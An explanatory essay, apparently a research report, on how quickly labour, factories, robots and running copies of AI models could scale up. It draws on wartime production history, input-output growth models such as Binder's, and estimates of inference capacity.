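Weight is a better measure of aircraft output than the number of planes, because factories moved towards heavy bombers. By weight, output grew about 12-fold in three years. Employment grew 3.7-fold, so each worker produced about 3.2 times as much. The workforce grew 2.4-fold in 1942 and 1.6-fold in 1943, then shrank slightly while output continued to rise.

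Shipyard employment grew 1.9× a year, from about 170,000 in mid-1940 to 1.7 million at the end of 1943. Shipbuilding was one of two whole industries that grew for several years at close to OpenAI's current pace.

Aircraft factories and shipyards could expand this quickly partly because they were small compared with the pool of workers they drew on. At their peak they employed about 3 million people, under 5% of the American labour force including the armed forces. Unemployment fell from almost 15% in 1940 to close to 1% in 1944. Millions of women took paid work for the first time, and by late 1943 women made up more than a third of the workforce in aircraft plants. Other workers came from farms, shops and car factories, which the government had ordered in early 1942 to stop making cars for civilians. A country with little unemployment today would have to take more of the workers for a build-out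 from other jobs.

Few of these people had ever built a ship or an aircraft, so managers changed the work to suit them. Shipyards replaced most riveting with welding, which novices could learn faster. They also built large sections of each ship on the ground, where welders could work facing down instead of overhead, and lifted the sections into place by crane. A beginner might learn one kind of weld in a few weeks and then do little else on the job.

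A government programme called Training Within Industry taught supervisors how to break a job into steps and teach it. Early on, it worked on a shortage of people who could grind lenses for military instruments, a trade that normally took about five years to learn. Its staff found that experienced grinders spent much of their time on simple tasks. By giving those tasks to other workers and teaching recruits only the difficult ones, they cut training to a few months.

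Even with money and planning, production took years to build up. Ford began building its Willow Run bomber factory in Michigan in spring 1941 and delivered only 56 aircraft in 1942. By 1944 it was finishing more than 400 a month.

### What people learned on the job

Wartime workers got faster with practice. In a 1945 study of shipbuilding, Allan Searle of the Bureau of Labor Statistics found that the hours of work per ship fell by 12 to 24% each time a yard doubled the total number it had built. If hours fall by 20% with each doubling, the hours needed for ship number n are

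h(n) = h(1) × n^(−0.32)

Learning of this kind is very quick at the start of a new product and slow after that. A yard that needed a million hours of labour for its first ship would need about 330,000 for its 32nd, but it would not cut the hours by the same proportion again until its 1,024th ship.

Later research attributes less of the productivity gain to workers' experience. In a 2001 paper, the economist Peter Thompson used records of the Liberty ships, a class of standard cargo ships. American yards built more than 2,700 of them. He showed that a large part of the gain came from new equipment, which earlier studies had left out, and that some of it reflected a decline in quality. Many Liberty ships developed hull cracks, and a few broke in two.

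Pressure also seems to have made wartime aircraft plants more productive. In *Learning by Necessity* (2024), Ethan Ilzetzki found that large orders raised productivity most in plants already close to full capacity. Managers who couldn't get more workers or machines found better ways to use what they had. This is encouraging for a rush to build data centres, although an aircraft plant made thousands of copies of one design, while each data centre has its own site, power supply and local rules.

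New workers don't always have to relearn what earlier workers learned. Steven Levitt, John List and Chad Syverson found that defects per car at a modern factory fell by about 70% in the first eight weeks of a production year. A second shift of different workers started later and almost immediately did as well as the first. By then, much of what the first shift had learned was part of the factory's equipment and procedures.

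### Ways around the limit

**Higher pay** works fastest, but much of its effect is to move workers from one job to another. It can also persuade trained workers to work longer hours. The average week in American manufacturing rose from about 38 hours in 1940 to 45 in 1944, equivalent to adding 19% to the workforce, but an employer can lengthen the week like this only once. Higher pay might also persuade older workers to stay. About a fifth of US electricians are over 55. If they retire evenly over ten years, persuading all of them to wait two more years would keep the occupation about 4% larger.

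When few extra people are available, higher spending mostly raises wages. The economist Austan Goolsbee found in 1998 that when the US government increased its research budget, a large share of the money went to higher salaries for scientists and engineers. He calculated that studies that ignored this overstated the spending's effect on research by as much as 30 to 50%.

**Immigration** avoids the training delay because another country has already trained the worker. TSMC brought in experienced technicians from Taiwan when it couldn't find enough people to install equipment at its first plant in Arizona. The effect on a whole economy is smaller. The US Congressional Budget Office estimated in early 2024 that the labour force in 2033 would be 5.2 million (about 3%) larger than it had previously expected, mostly because of higher immigration. The US has since restricted immigration, and Ma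 says the Trump administration's crackdown has largely cut off a traditional source of construction workers. Immigration also doesn't increase the world's total supply of labour, unless people become more productive by moving.

Shorter training did the most to expand the skilled workforce in the 1940s, and it depends on how far employers can divide up the work. Companies already build some of a data centre's electrical and cooling equipment as factory-made modules, which leaves less for electricians to do on site. Wiring a building is harder to divide, and licensing rules limit what an unqualified person may do. Spending on training is also small so far. Meta is spending $115 million on an academy it runs with ABC, according to Voltgrid News. At $10,000 per trainee, that would pay for 11,500 people, about 3% of the workers ABC thought the industry needed in 2026.

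**AI guidance** could shorten training further by telling a novice what to do at each step, for example through a headset with a camera. The best measurements of AI helping novices come from office work. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer service agents whose employer gave them an AI tool that suggested replies. With the tool, agents resolved 14% more problems per hour on average, and the least experienced resolved about a third more. Agents with two months' experience and the tool did as well as agents with more than six months' experience without it.

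There is much less evidence for manual work. In an experiment by Boeing and Iowa State University, trainees assembled a mock aircraft wing. Those who saw the instructions laid over a live picture of the parts on a tablet were about 30% faster than those who read them on a desktop computer, and made far fewer mistakes. The instructions were written in advance, so a system that can detect mistakes and answer questions might help more. But it was a short exercise with new trainees, and following instructions is only part of a trade. An electrician also needs manual skill that comes with practice, and has to recognise danger before touching anything.

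If AI guidance cut an electrician's training by two-thirds, as it did for the customer service agents, four years would become 16 months. With one apprentice for each qualified worker, the number of electricians could then grow by up to 68% a year, compared with 19% now. That would be very fast for a skilled trade, but still slower than the current growth in AI compute. Such growth could last only a few years. Starting from 820,000, the United States would have more than 10 million electricians within five years, about 6% of its labour force. Continued growth would then leave too few people for other jobs unless robots could do some of them.

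## Input-output tables: how fast factories and robots could reproduce themselves

If robots did the physical work, growth would depend on how fast industry could produce robots, factory machines, and the steel and electricity they require, rather than on training people. Economists can estimate that speed from input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. According to Binder, he used it in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. Military planners then used it to study how fast industry could prepare for a war with the Soviet Union.

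### An economy with two industries

Suppose an economy makes only steel and machines, and robots do all the work. A machine in a steel mill makes 40 tonnes of steel a year. A machine in a machine shop turns 10 tonnes of steel into one new machine a year. So making one new machine a year takes one machine in a shop and a quarter of a machine in a mill, or 1.25 machines in all.

With 100 machines in shops and 25 in mills, the economy makes new machines at a rate of 100 a year, or 0.8 for each one it has. If people put every new machine to work immediately, in the same proportions, the stock doubles in about ten months, growing at 0.8 per year, the economy's von Neumann growth rate. If a tenth of the machines wear out each year, the growth rate falls to 0.7.

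The economy can grow this fast only with the right mix of machines. If it starts with 50 machines in shops and 50 in mills, the mills can make four times as much steel as the shops can use. Sending every new machine to the shops would fix the imbalance in about 17 months, and the first doubling would take 13 months instead of 10.

### The American tables

Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* does this calculation for 398 American industries. The equation is

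x = U·x + W·x + g·C·x

Here x is a list of how much each industry produces. U gives the goods an industry uses up for each dollar of output, such as the steel in a car. W gives the goods that replace worn-out equipment. C gives the buildings and equipment an industry needs for each dollar of yearly output, so g·C·x is what all the industries must add to grow at rate g. The calculation sets household consumption and exports to zero. Only one mix of industries lets all of them grow together at the fastest possible rate, and a computer can find both the mix and the rate.

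The data on purchases come from the US government's input-output tables for 2017, and the data on equipment come from its estimates of what each industry owns. Binder adds public roads, water systems and power companies, since factories depend on them too. This raises total capital from about $27 trillion to about $34 trillion. The calculation assumes that machines replace all workers but that every industry otherwise keeps its 2017 methods.

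If labour were free and factories kept their present hours, the economy could grow at 0.61 per year. Most factories stop at night or at weekends, but factories run by robots wouldn't need to. A Census Bureau survey measures how much factories could make in an emergency by running around the clock, with realistic stops for maintenance. At that level, which Binder calls emergency utilisation, the growth rate would be 0.85 per year.

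### The cost of robots and compute

Automated labour isn't quite free. Binder assumes that a robot body costs $30,000 in mass production and replaces about four full-time workers, because it works nearly all 8,760 hours of the year while a person works about 2,000. At $30 an hour, it would do about $260,000 of work a year and pay for itself in six weeks.

Replacing workers also takes compute. Binder, like Erdil and Besiroglu, relies on Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing power, and concludes that a server with eight H100 chips can replace about 130 workers. That estimate is probably too high, because both calculations assume an H100 is about twice as fast as its rating. At the rated speed, the server could replace about 70.

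Correcting this would change the result only slightly. Robots and compute together lower growth from 0.85 to 0.79 per year, so labour costs are a small part of the total. But if robot bodies cost ten times as much and workers needed ten times as much compute, growth would fall to 0.46 and the doubling time would lengthen from 10.5 months to 18. Binder later wrote that a tenfold increase would not affect growth significantly, which seems inconsistent with these figures. Carlsmith's range covers four orders of magnitude, so a hundredfold increase in compute is also possible.

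### From 0.85 to 0.32

Each row of the table adds another cost to those above it. The last column shows the theoretical maximum, with every plant running every hour of the week.

| Costs included | Growth per year, present hours | Growth per year, emergency utilisation | Doubling time, emergency utilisation | Growth per year, no stops at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (free labour) | 0.61 | 0.85 | 9.8 months | 1.38 |
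| Robots and compute | 0.56 | 0.79 | 10.5 months | 1.26 |
| Dearer mining and energy | 0.51 | 0.70 | 12 months | 1.20 |
| Construction lags | 0.45 | 0.59 | 14 months | 0.95 |
| Consumption | 0.23 | 0.32 | 26 months | 0.57 |

Mining gets more expensive as people use up the best deposits. To allow for this, Binder assumes that extracting a given amount of fuel or ore takes twice as much equipment. Most of the resulting slowdown comes from oil and gas.

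Metals matter less. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's capital would take about as much copper as has been mined so far. Miners would have to turn to poorer ore, with about 0.37% copper instead of today's 0.5%, and would need about 1.4 times as much equipment per tonne of copper. If the economy grew to ten times today's size, they would be mining ore with about 0.15% copper. Below roughly 0.1%, copper is bound up in ordinary rock, and extracting it could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Before ore got that poor, manufacturers could switch much of their wiring to aluminium, which is far more abundant.

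Oil would run short much sooner. People have extracted about 1,570 billion barrels, and about 1,500 billion recoverable barrels remain. Binder estimates that doubling the economy with today's methods would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, and making it five times as large would take 2,500 to 3,500 billion.

After one or two doublings, the economy would need another source of energy. Binder's correction is also meant to cover this, but it looks too small. When the model replaces fossil fuels with solar panels and four hours of battery storage, at expected 2030 prices, growth drops to 0.45 per year, before any allowance for construction lags or consumption. With nuclear power it is 0.50. Four hours of storage also wouldn't be enough for a reliable supply, as Binder agreed in the discussion under *The AI Industrial Explosion*. An economy that gave up fossil fuels would therefore grow more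 slowly than 0.59 per year, and Binder has since put its doubling time at closer to two years than one.

The last row allows for people consuming part of the output, using a standard economic model of how people weigh consuming now against consuming more later. Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce. Binder expects an automated economy to reinvest much more, because within about two years a country that reinvested everything would have twice the output of a rival that started out equal but reinvested half. Governments would therefore have a strong reason to save, but voters may still want to enjoy some of the new wealth.

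### Why delays matter more in a fast economy

Suppose new machines in the two-industry economy take half a year to deliver and install. The machines that start work today are then the ones the economy made six months ago, when it was smaller. If a is the growth rate without a delay and τ is the delay in years, the growth rate g satisfies

g·e^(gτ) = a

The term e^(gτ) is how much the economy grows during the delay. With a = 0.8 and τ = 0.5, g is about 0.59, because e^(0.59 × 0.5) is about 1.34 and 0.59 × 1.34 is about 0.8. The economy doubles in 1.2 years instead of 0.9. (It is a coincidence that Binder's figure with lags is also 0.59.)

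The same half-year delay has very different effects at different speeds:

| Growth per year without the delay | Growth per year with it | Doubling time without the delay | Doubling time with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.0198 | 34.7 years | 35.0 years |
| 0.8 | 0.59 | 10 months | 14 months |
| 1.6 | 0.98 | 5 months | 8.5 months |
| 8 | 2.4 | 1 month | 3.5 months |

A half-year delay is a tiny part of a 35-year doubling time but more than half of a ten-month one, so as growth gets faster, making machines more productive helps less and shortening the delay helps more. In the table, raising productivity tenfold, from 0.8 to 8, makes the economy grow only about four times as fast.

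Binder assumes an average delay of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. Because builders add materials gradually, the six-month average corresponds to about a year of construction. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years, and chip plants take longer. With an average delay of two years for buildings and none for equipment, the rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.49.

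Binder later gave each industry its own delay and got a similar result. That version counts the time to make and install things but leaves out permits and order queues. Turbines and transformers currently have queues of several years. In a steadily growing economy, suppliers would in principle have expanded enough to prevent such queues, but at the start of a boom they would probably get longer.

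### The first doublings

The American economy of 2017 was badly unbalanced for fast growth. Machinery made up about 1% of output but would make up 17% in the fastest-growing mix, and construction would rise from about 5% to 20%. Binder therefore also modelled the transition between the two mixes, dividing the economy into 71 industries and finding the fastest route that doesn't reduce anyone's consumption.

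Machinery and metals double within months, because the economy makes so little of them at first and can redirect much of its output towards them. Electricity and other utilities take much longer, because they are already a large industry and new power plants need a lot of equipment. With half of output reinvested and half-year construction lags, utilities take 4.3 years to double and another 2.3 years to double again. By then the economy has nearly reached the best mix.

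Reinvesting more than about 70% of output barely speeds up the first doubling, because the industries that make machines can't absorb the money any faster. Converting existing buildings saves a few months at most, because most of them are homes, shops and offices that people still use or that would make poor factories.

In a version of the model without construction lags, the number of robots passes 20 million about four years after AI becomes able to do every job and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth year. Investors might hesitate and the first automated factories might go wrong, which would add time. Companies might also have built many robots before that starting point, which would shorten the transition.

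### Redesigned factories and the energy limit

Businesses chose their 2017 production methods when labour was expensive, and they would choose differently if it were nearly free. Binder's next calculation allows for this and gives a growth rate of 1 to 2 per year, or a doubling time of four to eight months.

The most certain saving comes from leaving out whatever exists only for human workers, such as offices, payroll departments and drivers' cabs. Together with shorter construction times, this raises growth to 0.88 per year. Running every plant more like the best ones and building cheaper machines that wear out sooner would also help. Making a machine last 30 years is wasteful in an economy that doubles every year, because after ten years the machine is less than a thousandth of the total stock. Binder estimates that these changes, along with using more robot labour and less equipment, could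 bring growth to 1.28 per year.

Some of the best methods for fast growth are old. A 1947 steel mill employed many more people than a modern mill but needed less equipment per tonne of steel. Binder let the model choose between American methods from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017 for 97 products that have changed little enough to compare. Combined with most of the other changes, this gave growth of up to 1.84 per year. But economists know much less about how a 1947 mill would perform with robots than about how a modern factory performs with people, and the calculation doesn't include the rising cost of mining and energy.

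Energy limits growth more tightly than anything else. A power system's payback time is how long it takes to produce as much energy as was used to build it. It can't supply the energy for a copy of itself any sooner, so it can't grow faster than 1 divided by the payback time. If solar panels supplied all of an automated economy's electricity, the payback time for power generation, counting everything that goes into building it, would be about 1.6 years with current technology. That would limit growth to 0.64 per year even if nothing else constrained it. The other industries have payback times of about a month or less.

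More advanced technology could shorten this dramatically. Binder designed a solar power system for one year of use, with very thin panels that need little protection from the weather. It would generate as much energy as was used to make it in about ten days. After allowing for the factories that make it and the time materials spend in transit, the system could double in between ten days and a month. This is a limit for energy alone. It also depends on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale, and robots and chips have much longer supply chains than solar panels.

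### Davidson and Hadshar's three stages

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, describes three stages of physical growth. In the first, AI directs human workers. In the second, robots take over the work and build more robots. In the third, very small machines build almost anything, and their numbers double in days or weeks.

Davidson and Hadshar think the first stage could raise physical output about tenfold. They multiply a factor of 2 for more productive workers, 3 for better-run firms and 2 for office workers who move into manual jobs. A tenfold gain is far more than anyone has measured. Customer service agents, for example, became 14% more productive with AI help. Many metal and chemical plants also run day and night already, as a reader of *The Industrial Explosion* pointed out, so better-instructed workers might not get much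 more out of them.

For the second stage, they estimate the doubling time in two ways. American manufacturers produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment, so they would need about two years to produce as much value as they own. If each new machine were put to work immediately, the buildings and equipment would double in about 17 months. If their factories ran at night and were better managed, manufacturers might need a year or less.

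The other estimate starts from a $100,000 robot that does the work of six people earning $40,000 a year. It would earn back its cost in five months. But making robots at that pace would require new factories, and building those in weeks would be extremely expensive. This raises the estimate to one or two years, though cheap AI engineers and managers might lower it to about one year.

These results are close to Binder's, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting the first method and give the second less weight. Both methods also assume that people reinvest everything. Davidson said in the comments that the doublings would take five times as long if people kept reinvesting only a fifth of output. The note also states its conclusion inconsistently, giving about a year in the main text and "a few years" at the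 end of its appendix.

Davidson and Hadshar expect physical growth to start later than growth in software. Work on a computer leaves records that AI can learn from, while data about physical work is expensive to collect. AI research also covers a narrower range of tasks than physical work, and all of it happens on computers. They expect physical growth to be slower at first, too. A company can run millions of copies of a new AI system as soon as training ends, but building millions of robots would take years, even with a perfect design. Building a complex factory also takes longer than training a model.

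Growth might then accelerate. In related industries, costs have typically halved after production doubled between one and five times. If the cost of making robots fell at the same pace, their growth rate would double each time that cost halved. The limit of days or weeks on doubling time is based on how fast animals reproduce. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. Davidson conceded to a critic that this isn't really an upper bound, because engineers might do better than evolution. They might also do worse, because robots need factories to reproduce and animals don't.

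### Robots so far

The most recent doubling of the number of robots in the world took six years, according to Forethought. Yearly production is growing much faster for some kinds of robot than for others. The estimates below are from *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for Epoch AI. The annual growth factors follow from the doubling times.

| Kind of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of production | Annual growth factor |
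|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 4× |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months | 2.3× |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years | 1.09× |
| Wheeled robots (mostly vacuum cleaners) | 33 million | 3.5 years | 1.2× |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years | 1.3× |

Humanoid production is growing at about 1.39 per year, more than twice the 0.59 that Binder calculates for an automated economy with 2017 methods and construction lags. But it started from almost nothing, and most buyers want the robots for research or publicity. Robotic arms are a better guide to how much work robots do in factories, and their production grows by only 9% a year. Figure, an American company that had made about 350 humanoids, has gone from making one a day to one an hour and expects to make about 55 a week, or almost 3,000 a year. That would equal nearly a fifth of the world's output in 2025.

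These trends show what happens when robots can't yet do most jobs. Binder's calculation starts when they can, so slow growth today doesn't contradict it. But slow growth today does mean the boom would start from a very small base.

Denain and Rivière estimate how fast production could rise from that base if demand suddenly jumped at the end of 2027, assuming people still run the factories. A new robot factory takes six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. Each humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them, so if robot makers bought the world's entire current supply, they could make about 500,000 humanoids a year.

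Unlike advanced chips, reducers don't need clean rooms, and Chinese companies are already expanding production. Denain and Rivière think 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million is plausible. If production keeps accelerating, that is roughly in line with Binder's 20 million robots after four years.

Binder's price of $30,000 also depends on large volumes. Todd (2025), in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, put the cost of a humanoid at about $100,000 at perhaps 10,000 a year, and assumed that costs fall by 20% each time production doubles. The price would then reach $30,000 at about 420,000 robots a year. Robot makers could build that many with close to the present supply of reducers, but only by taking nearly all of it from other buyers.

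### How far to trust the tables

Leontief's steel forecast covered five years in which the economy changed fairly little, but Binder's calculation assumes that machinery's share of output rises 16-fold while every industry keeps the same methods. With so much more production, engineers would surely find cheaper methods, so this assumption makes the estimate cautious in one way. But demand for that much more machinery could also cause shortages that don't appear in the 2017 figures.

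Mines are a likely source of delay. A critic of *The Industrial Explosion* objected that getting from exploration to a finished feasibility study usually takes more than a decade, and that planning and construction take another four years or so. Davidson replied that a delay doesn't determine the doubling time. If robots doubled every year and mines took three years to build, people could start eight times as many mines as they currently needed, because there would be eight times as many robots when the mines opened.

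That is correct and follows from the lag formula, but people would be paying for eight times as many mines as they were using. When Binder multiplies the equipment needed for metals and other minerals by ten, the separate effects add up to a fall in growth from 0.79 to about 0.63 per year. Slow mines would therefore reduce growth noticeably without preventing it, provided somebody started them years before the demand existed.

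The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects more broadly that producing 30 times today's GDP would take more of the resources we currently use than the world has. Binder's figures support this for oil. The usual answer is that people have always found substitutes, and Davidson argues that sceptics should explain why this would stop. Another reader of *The Industrial Explosion* replied that the economy has grown perhaps 10,000- to 100,000-fold in the past 10,000 years. Given that record, a resource shortage would be surprising during the next tenfold increase, but much less surprising during the next thousandfold increase.

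The tables also measure goods in dollars. A million dollars' worth of steel is roughly the same amount of steel each time, but a million dollars' worth of machinery could be forty ordinary lathes or a small part of one specialised machine. Binder argues that the tables are detailed enough for dollars to stand in for physical quantities. He forecasts physical output rather than GDP because full automation would change prices completely. Dollars are a better measure of quantity for electricity and metals than for equipment that only one company can make.

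Such equipment often comes from abroad, but the calculation treats the United States as a closed economy, in effect assuming that American industry could use its own methods to make whatever it now imports. Results from other countries are somewhat reassuring. With free labour and present working hours, the growth rate ranges from 0.39 per year in Germany to 0.68 in France, excluding Britain and Ireland, whose data are unreliable. But those tables divide each economy into only 45 industries, and all these countries import specialised equipment too.

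Chip-making is the hardest industry to model this way. The purchasing data cover 398 industries, but the data on buildings and equipment cover only about 70. Binder gives each detailed industry the average for its broader group, so a chip plant counts as needing no more equipment per dollar of output than the average electronics factory, though it needs far more. The model also doesn't treat the lithography machines that only ASML can make as a separate constraint.

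In the discussion under *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder acknowledged that a chip bottleneck might be hidden inside a larger sector and planned to check. Binder still doubted it would slow growth much, because data centres make up only about 0.5% of output in the fastest-growing mix, so the economy could afford to spend several times as much on chips and to build plants well ahead of demand. The commenter who raised the problem questioned whether more spending could expand such a complex industry quickly enough, and thought that even if chips didn't hold back the first doubling, they might hold back the fourth.

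## Running copies of AI software: measurements and limits

Copying an AI model's weights takes seconds, while building robots and chip plants takes months or years. Kimi K2.6, a freely downloadable Chinese model, has about a trillion weights, which take up 500 gigabytes at 4 bits each. A fast data centre link, at 400 gigabits a second, could copy that file in ten seconds. But the kind of rack that runs the model contains 72 Nvidia chips, which cost about $3 million.

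The number of copies at work therefore depends on hardware:

copies = available compute ÷ compute per copy

Available compute grows mostly through chip sales, which You found were rising about 2.5× a year. Compute per copy depends on software and on the work people give the copies, so it can rise or fall much faster.

### What the training hardware can run afterwards

After training a model, a company can run it on the same chips. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The parameters a model uses for a given token are called its active parameters. Kimi K2.6, for example, uses only 32 billion of its trillion parameters for each token. The model multiplies each active parameter by a number and adds up the results, so a model with N active parameters needs about 2N operations per token. Training needs about 6N, because the model must also work out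 how to adjust its parameters after making a prediction, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as the prediction itself.

Training on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND operations. If it lasts T seconds, the chips perform 6ND/T operations per second. A copy that produces r tokens per second needs 2N·r. Dividing the first rate by the second gives

copies ≈ 3D / (T·r)

The model's size, N, cancels out because a larger model takes proportionally more computing both to train and to run. If training uses 15 trillion tokens and lasts 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds), and each copy runs at 100 tokens per second, the training hardware could run about 58,000 copies. Working around the clock, they would put in as many hours as 240,000 people with a 40-hour week, compared with the 8,000 employees OpenAI planned to have by the end of 2026.

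The formula covers only training on existing text. Developers now also use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Generating the attempts also takes compute. If reinforcement learning doubles the total training compute and the company still finishes in 90 days, it needs twice as many chips and can later run twice as many copies. If it keeps the same chips and trains for 180 days, the number of copies stays at 58,000. But reinforcement learning tends to produce models that reason at length before they answer, so each copy may finish fewer tasks in a day.

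### Memory and long texts

Chips usually run models less efficiently than they train them. During training, they process large amounts of text in parallel. A working copy writes one token at a time, and the chips have to read the weights from memory for each token. Epoch AI calculates that a rack of 72 GB200 chips takes about 0.9 milliseconds to read all of Kimi K2.6's weights. If the rack ran a single copy, its arithmetic units would be idle for nearly all of that time.

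Operators therefore run many copies as a batch and use each reading of the weights for all of them. A copy rarely has its own set of weights in memory and usually shares one with hundreds of others. With requests of 8,000 tokens, the rack's total output rises until about 870 copies share it. Beyond that, the rack's arithmetic speed limits output, and adding copies only slows the others down.

Each copy also needs its own memory, called the KV cache, for intermediate results from the text it is working on. For Kimi K2.6, the cache takes about 280 megabytes for 8,000 tokens, which works out to about 4.5 gigabytes for 128,000. The chips have to read the whole cache for every new token, and batching doesn't reduce this reading because copies working on different texts can't share a cache.

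Epoch AI checked its calculation against 111 test runs and found that the chips achieved about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory speed. It estimates that a rack produces about 400,000 tokens a second. The rule of 2N operations per token would give 11 million, but part of the difference is because the rack also has to read eight tokens for every one it writes. If a company's chips did a fifth as much useful work running its model as they did training it, the 58,000 copies would fall to about 12,000.

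Text length makes an even larger difference. The table shows the total output Kimi K2.6 could produce on all the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025, which make up about 40% of the world's AI compute. The last column divides that total by 35 tokens per second, roughly the slowest speed that users find acceptable.

| Tokens read for every 1,000 written | Tokens written per second | Copies at 35 tokens per second |
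|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 570 million |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 170 million |
| 128,000 | 0.5 billion | 14 million |

The same hardware can run 40 times as many copies answering short questions as copies working through a large body of code. These figures treat each request as new, but an agent (a model that carries out a task in many steps) usually returns to text it has already read. If the KV cache for that text is still in memory, the chips don't need to process the text again, though the cache still takes up memory. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that the cache could be reused more than 95% of the time in its collection of coding sessions.

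Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, made a similar estimate for more capable models. Because high-bandwidth memory limits chip production, they used projected memory shipments for 2025 to 2027 to estimate how many GB300 chips manufacturers could make. They then multiplied that number by how many agents each chip could run. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives the result as 30 to 170 million agents running the best models. If these agents ran continuously, they would work as many hours as roughly 140 to 700 million full-time employees. For comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers.

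With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper Chinese model, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents, 11 to 63 times as many. If compute grows 2.5× a year, an equal increase from added compute would take about two and a half to four and a half years, so the choice of model affects the number of agents more than the next few years of chip production.

Li and Bye's totals also assume that data centres are ready for all the chips and that every chip runs agents, though AI companies need many chips for training and experiments. If only a fifth of the compute served customers, it would support 6 to 34 million of the most capable agents.

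### Training once and running many copies

Unlike a trained engineer, a trained AI model can work on thousands of tasks at once. Epoch AI argues that this gives AI increasing returns to scale, meaning that doubling the inputs more than doubles the output.

The argument needs two assumptions. The first is that twice as many copies of a model do twice as much work. The second is that developers can trade training compute for running compute, so that ten times as much training lets them cut running compute by a factor of 10^c and get the same performance. For example, they can train a small model for longer than usual, or teach it to imitate a larger one. The trade also works in reverse, since a model with less training can make up for it by reasoning for longer or by making several attempts and keeping the best. If I is the compute used to run the model and X is the compute used to train it,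 the two assumptions together imply

output ∝ I · X^c

A company with twice as many chips can double both I and X, which multiplies output by 2^(1+c). Epoch AI's earlier research suggests that c is around 1, in which case output would quadruple, but this estimate is very uncertain. If c were 0.5, output would rise 2.8-fold. New inventions make people more productive too, but nobody can train one person exceptionally well and then copy them.

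Epoch AI extends this to a hypothetical economy where AI uses chips to make more chips. Each time the stock of chips doubles, training compute doubles, the models become more efficient, and the stock grows faster. But this economy assumes that chips never wear out and that producing them takes only other chips. Real chips need lithography machines, memory and electricity, which is why compute sales grow 2.5× a year instead of accelerating.

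Epoch AI expects increasing returns to last for only a limited number of doublings, even without AI-made chips. Training compute can be traded for running compute only over a few orders of magnitude. Beyond some point, more training no longer improves performance on a given task, and producing a token always takes some computing.

The first assumption is harder to defend. A tenth copy of a program that checks invoices is useless if nine copies can check them all. Epoch AI also leaves out the fall in price that would probably follow a large increase in AI output. Extra chips let a company run more copies straight away, but using them to train a better model may take months.

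### Getting more work from each chip

Developers have cut the cost of running AI much faster than chipmakers have improved chips. Stewart reports that *The plunging price of thought*, by David Roodman and Luke Emberson, found that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance fell about 47% per quarter over three years, or around 13× a year. It fell four times as fast as the cost of DNA sequencing and 18 times as fast as the cost of lithium batteries.

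Part of that comes from cheaper chips, which are already counted in the growth in compute. If computing per dollar improves 1.5× a year, other savings account for a factor of about 8.7. If these all came from more efficient models rather than lower profit margins, then together with 2.5× growth in compute, they would multiply the number of copies the world could run by about 22 each year. That applies to copies of a model with fixed ability, such as last year's best model.

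Individual tasks differ widely from the average. According to Epoch AI, the cost of reaching a given performance milestone has fallen by between 9× and 900× a year, depending on the milestone. By the same arithmetic, the number of copies would grow by between 15× and 1,500× a year. Extrapolating the higher rate would be unwise, since two years of 900× declines would make a task 810,000 times cheaper. Even the lower rate is six times the growth in compute.

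In practice, the number of copies grows much more slowly, because most companies switch to better models as they come out, and the newest models are often large. In May 2026, GPT-5.5 cost 7.5 times as much per output token as Kimi K2.6, whose overall score on capability tests was close to that of GPT-5 from nine months earlier.

Counts of H100-equivalents also leave out some differences between chips. For example, the B300's extra memory lets it hold the KV caches of more copies than the B200 can. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced the Inference Performance Index, which compares chips on memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. Communication matters because operators divide large models among many chips, which must exchange results for every token.

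In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li combined the index with chip sales to calculate growth of 4.6× for agent work and 2.6× for rated compute. These figures imply that the average H100-equivalent could support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. However, the gain covers only one year and may partly reflect a change of product, like the jump in performance per dollar when buyers switched to Blackwell chips. In May, Epoch AI had projected growth of 3.4× a year for a fixed model and length of text.

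Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models and hardware, measures capacity more directly. It replays recorded coding sessions on a system to find the most agents the system can run at once without responding too slowly. It then divides that number by the power the system draws to get agents per megawatt. Where electricity is the scarcest input, this ratio matters more than agents per chip.

Some of these gains disappear because models use more tokens per task. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models were giving longer answers to benchmark questions, and agents use far more tokens than a chatbot answering a question. If global capacity grows 4.6× in a year but each task takes five times as many tokens, the world's chips complete slightly fewer tasks than a year earlier.

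A team of three software developers ran about 100 coding agents that used 603 billion tokens in 30 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw creator burned through $1.3 million in OpenAI API tokens*. That is roughly 2,300 tokens per second for each agent, 23 times the rate in the 58,000-copy calculation. The agents were probably rereading most of these tokens, because the average request used about 79,000. Each agent cost around $13,000 a month, or $18 an hour if it ran continuously. OpenAI, which employs the team's leader, paid the bill.

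### How fast people are putting copies to work

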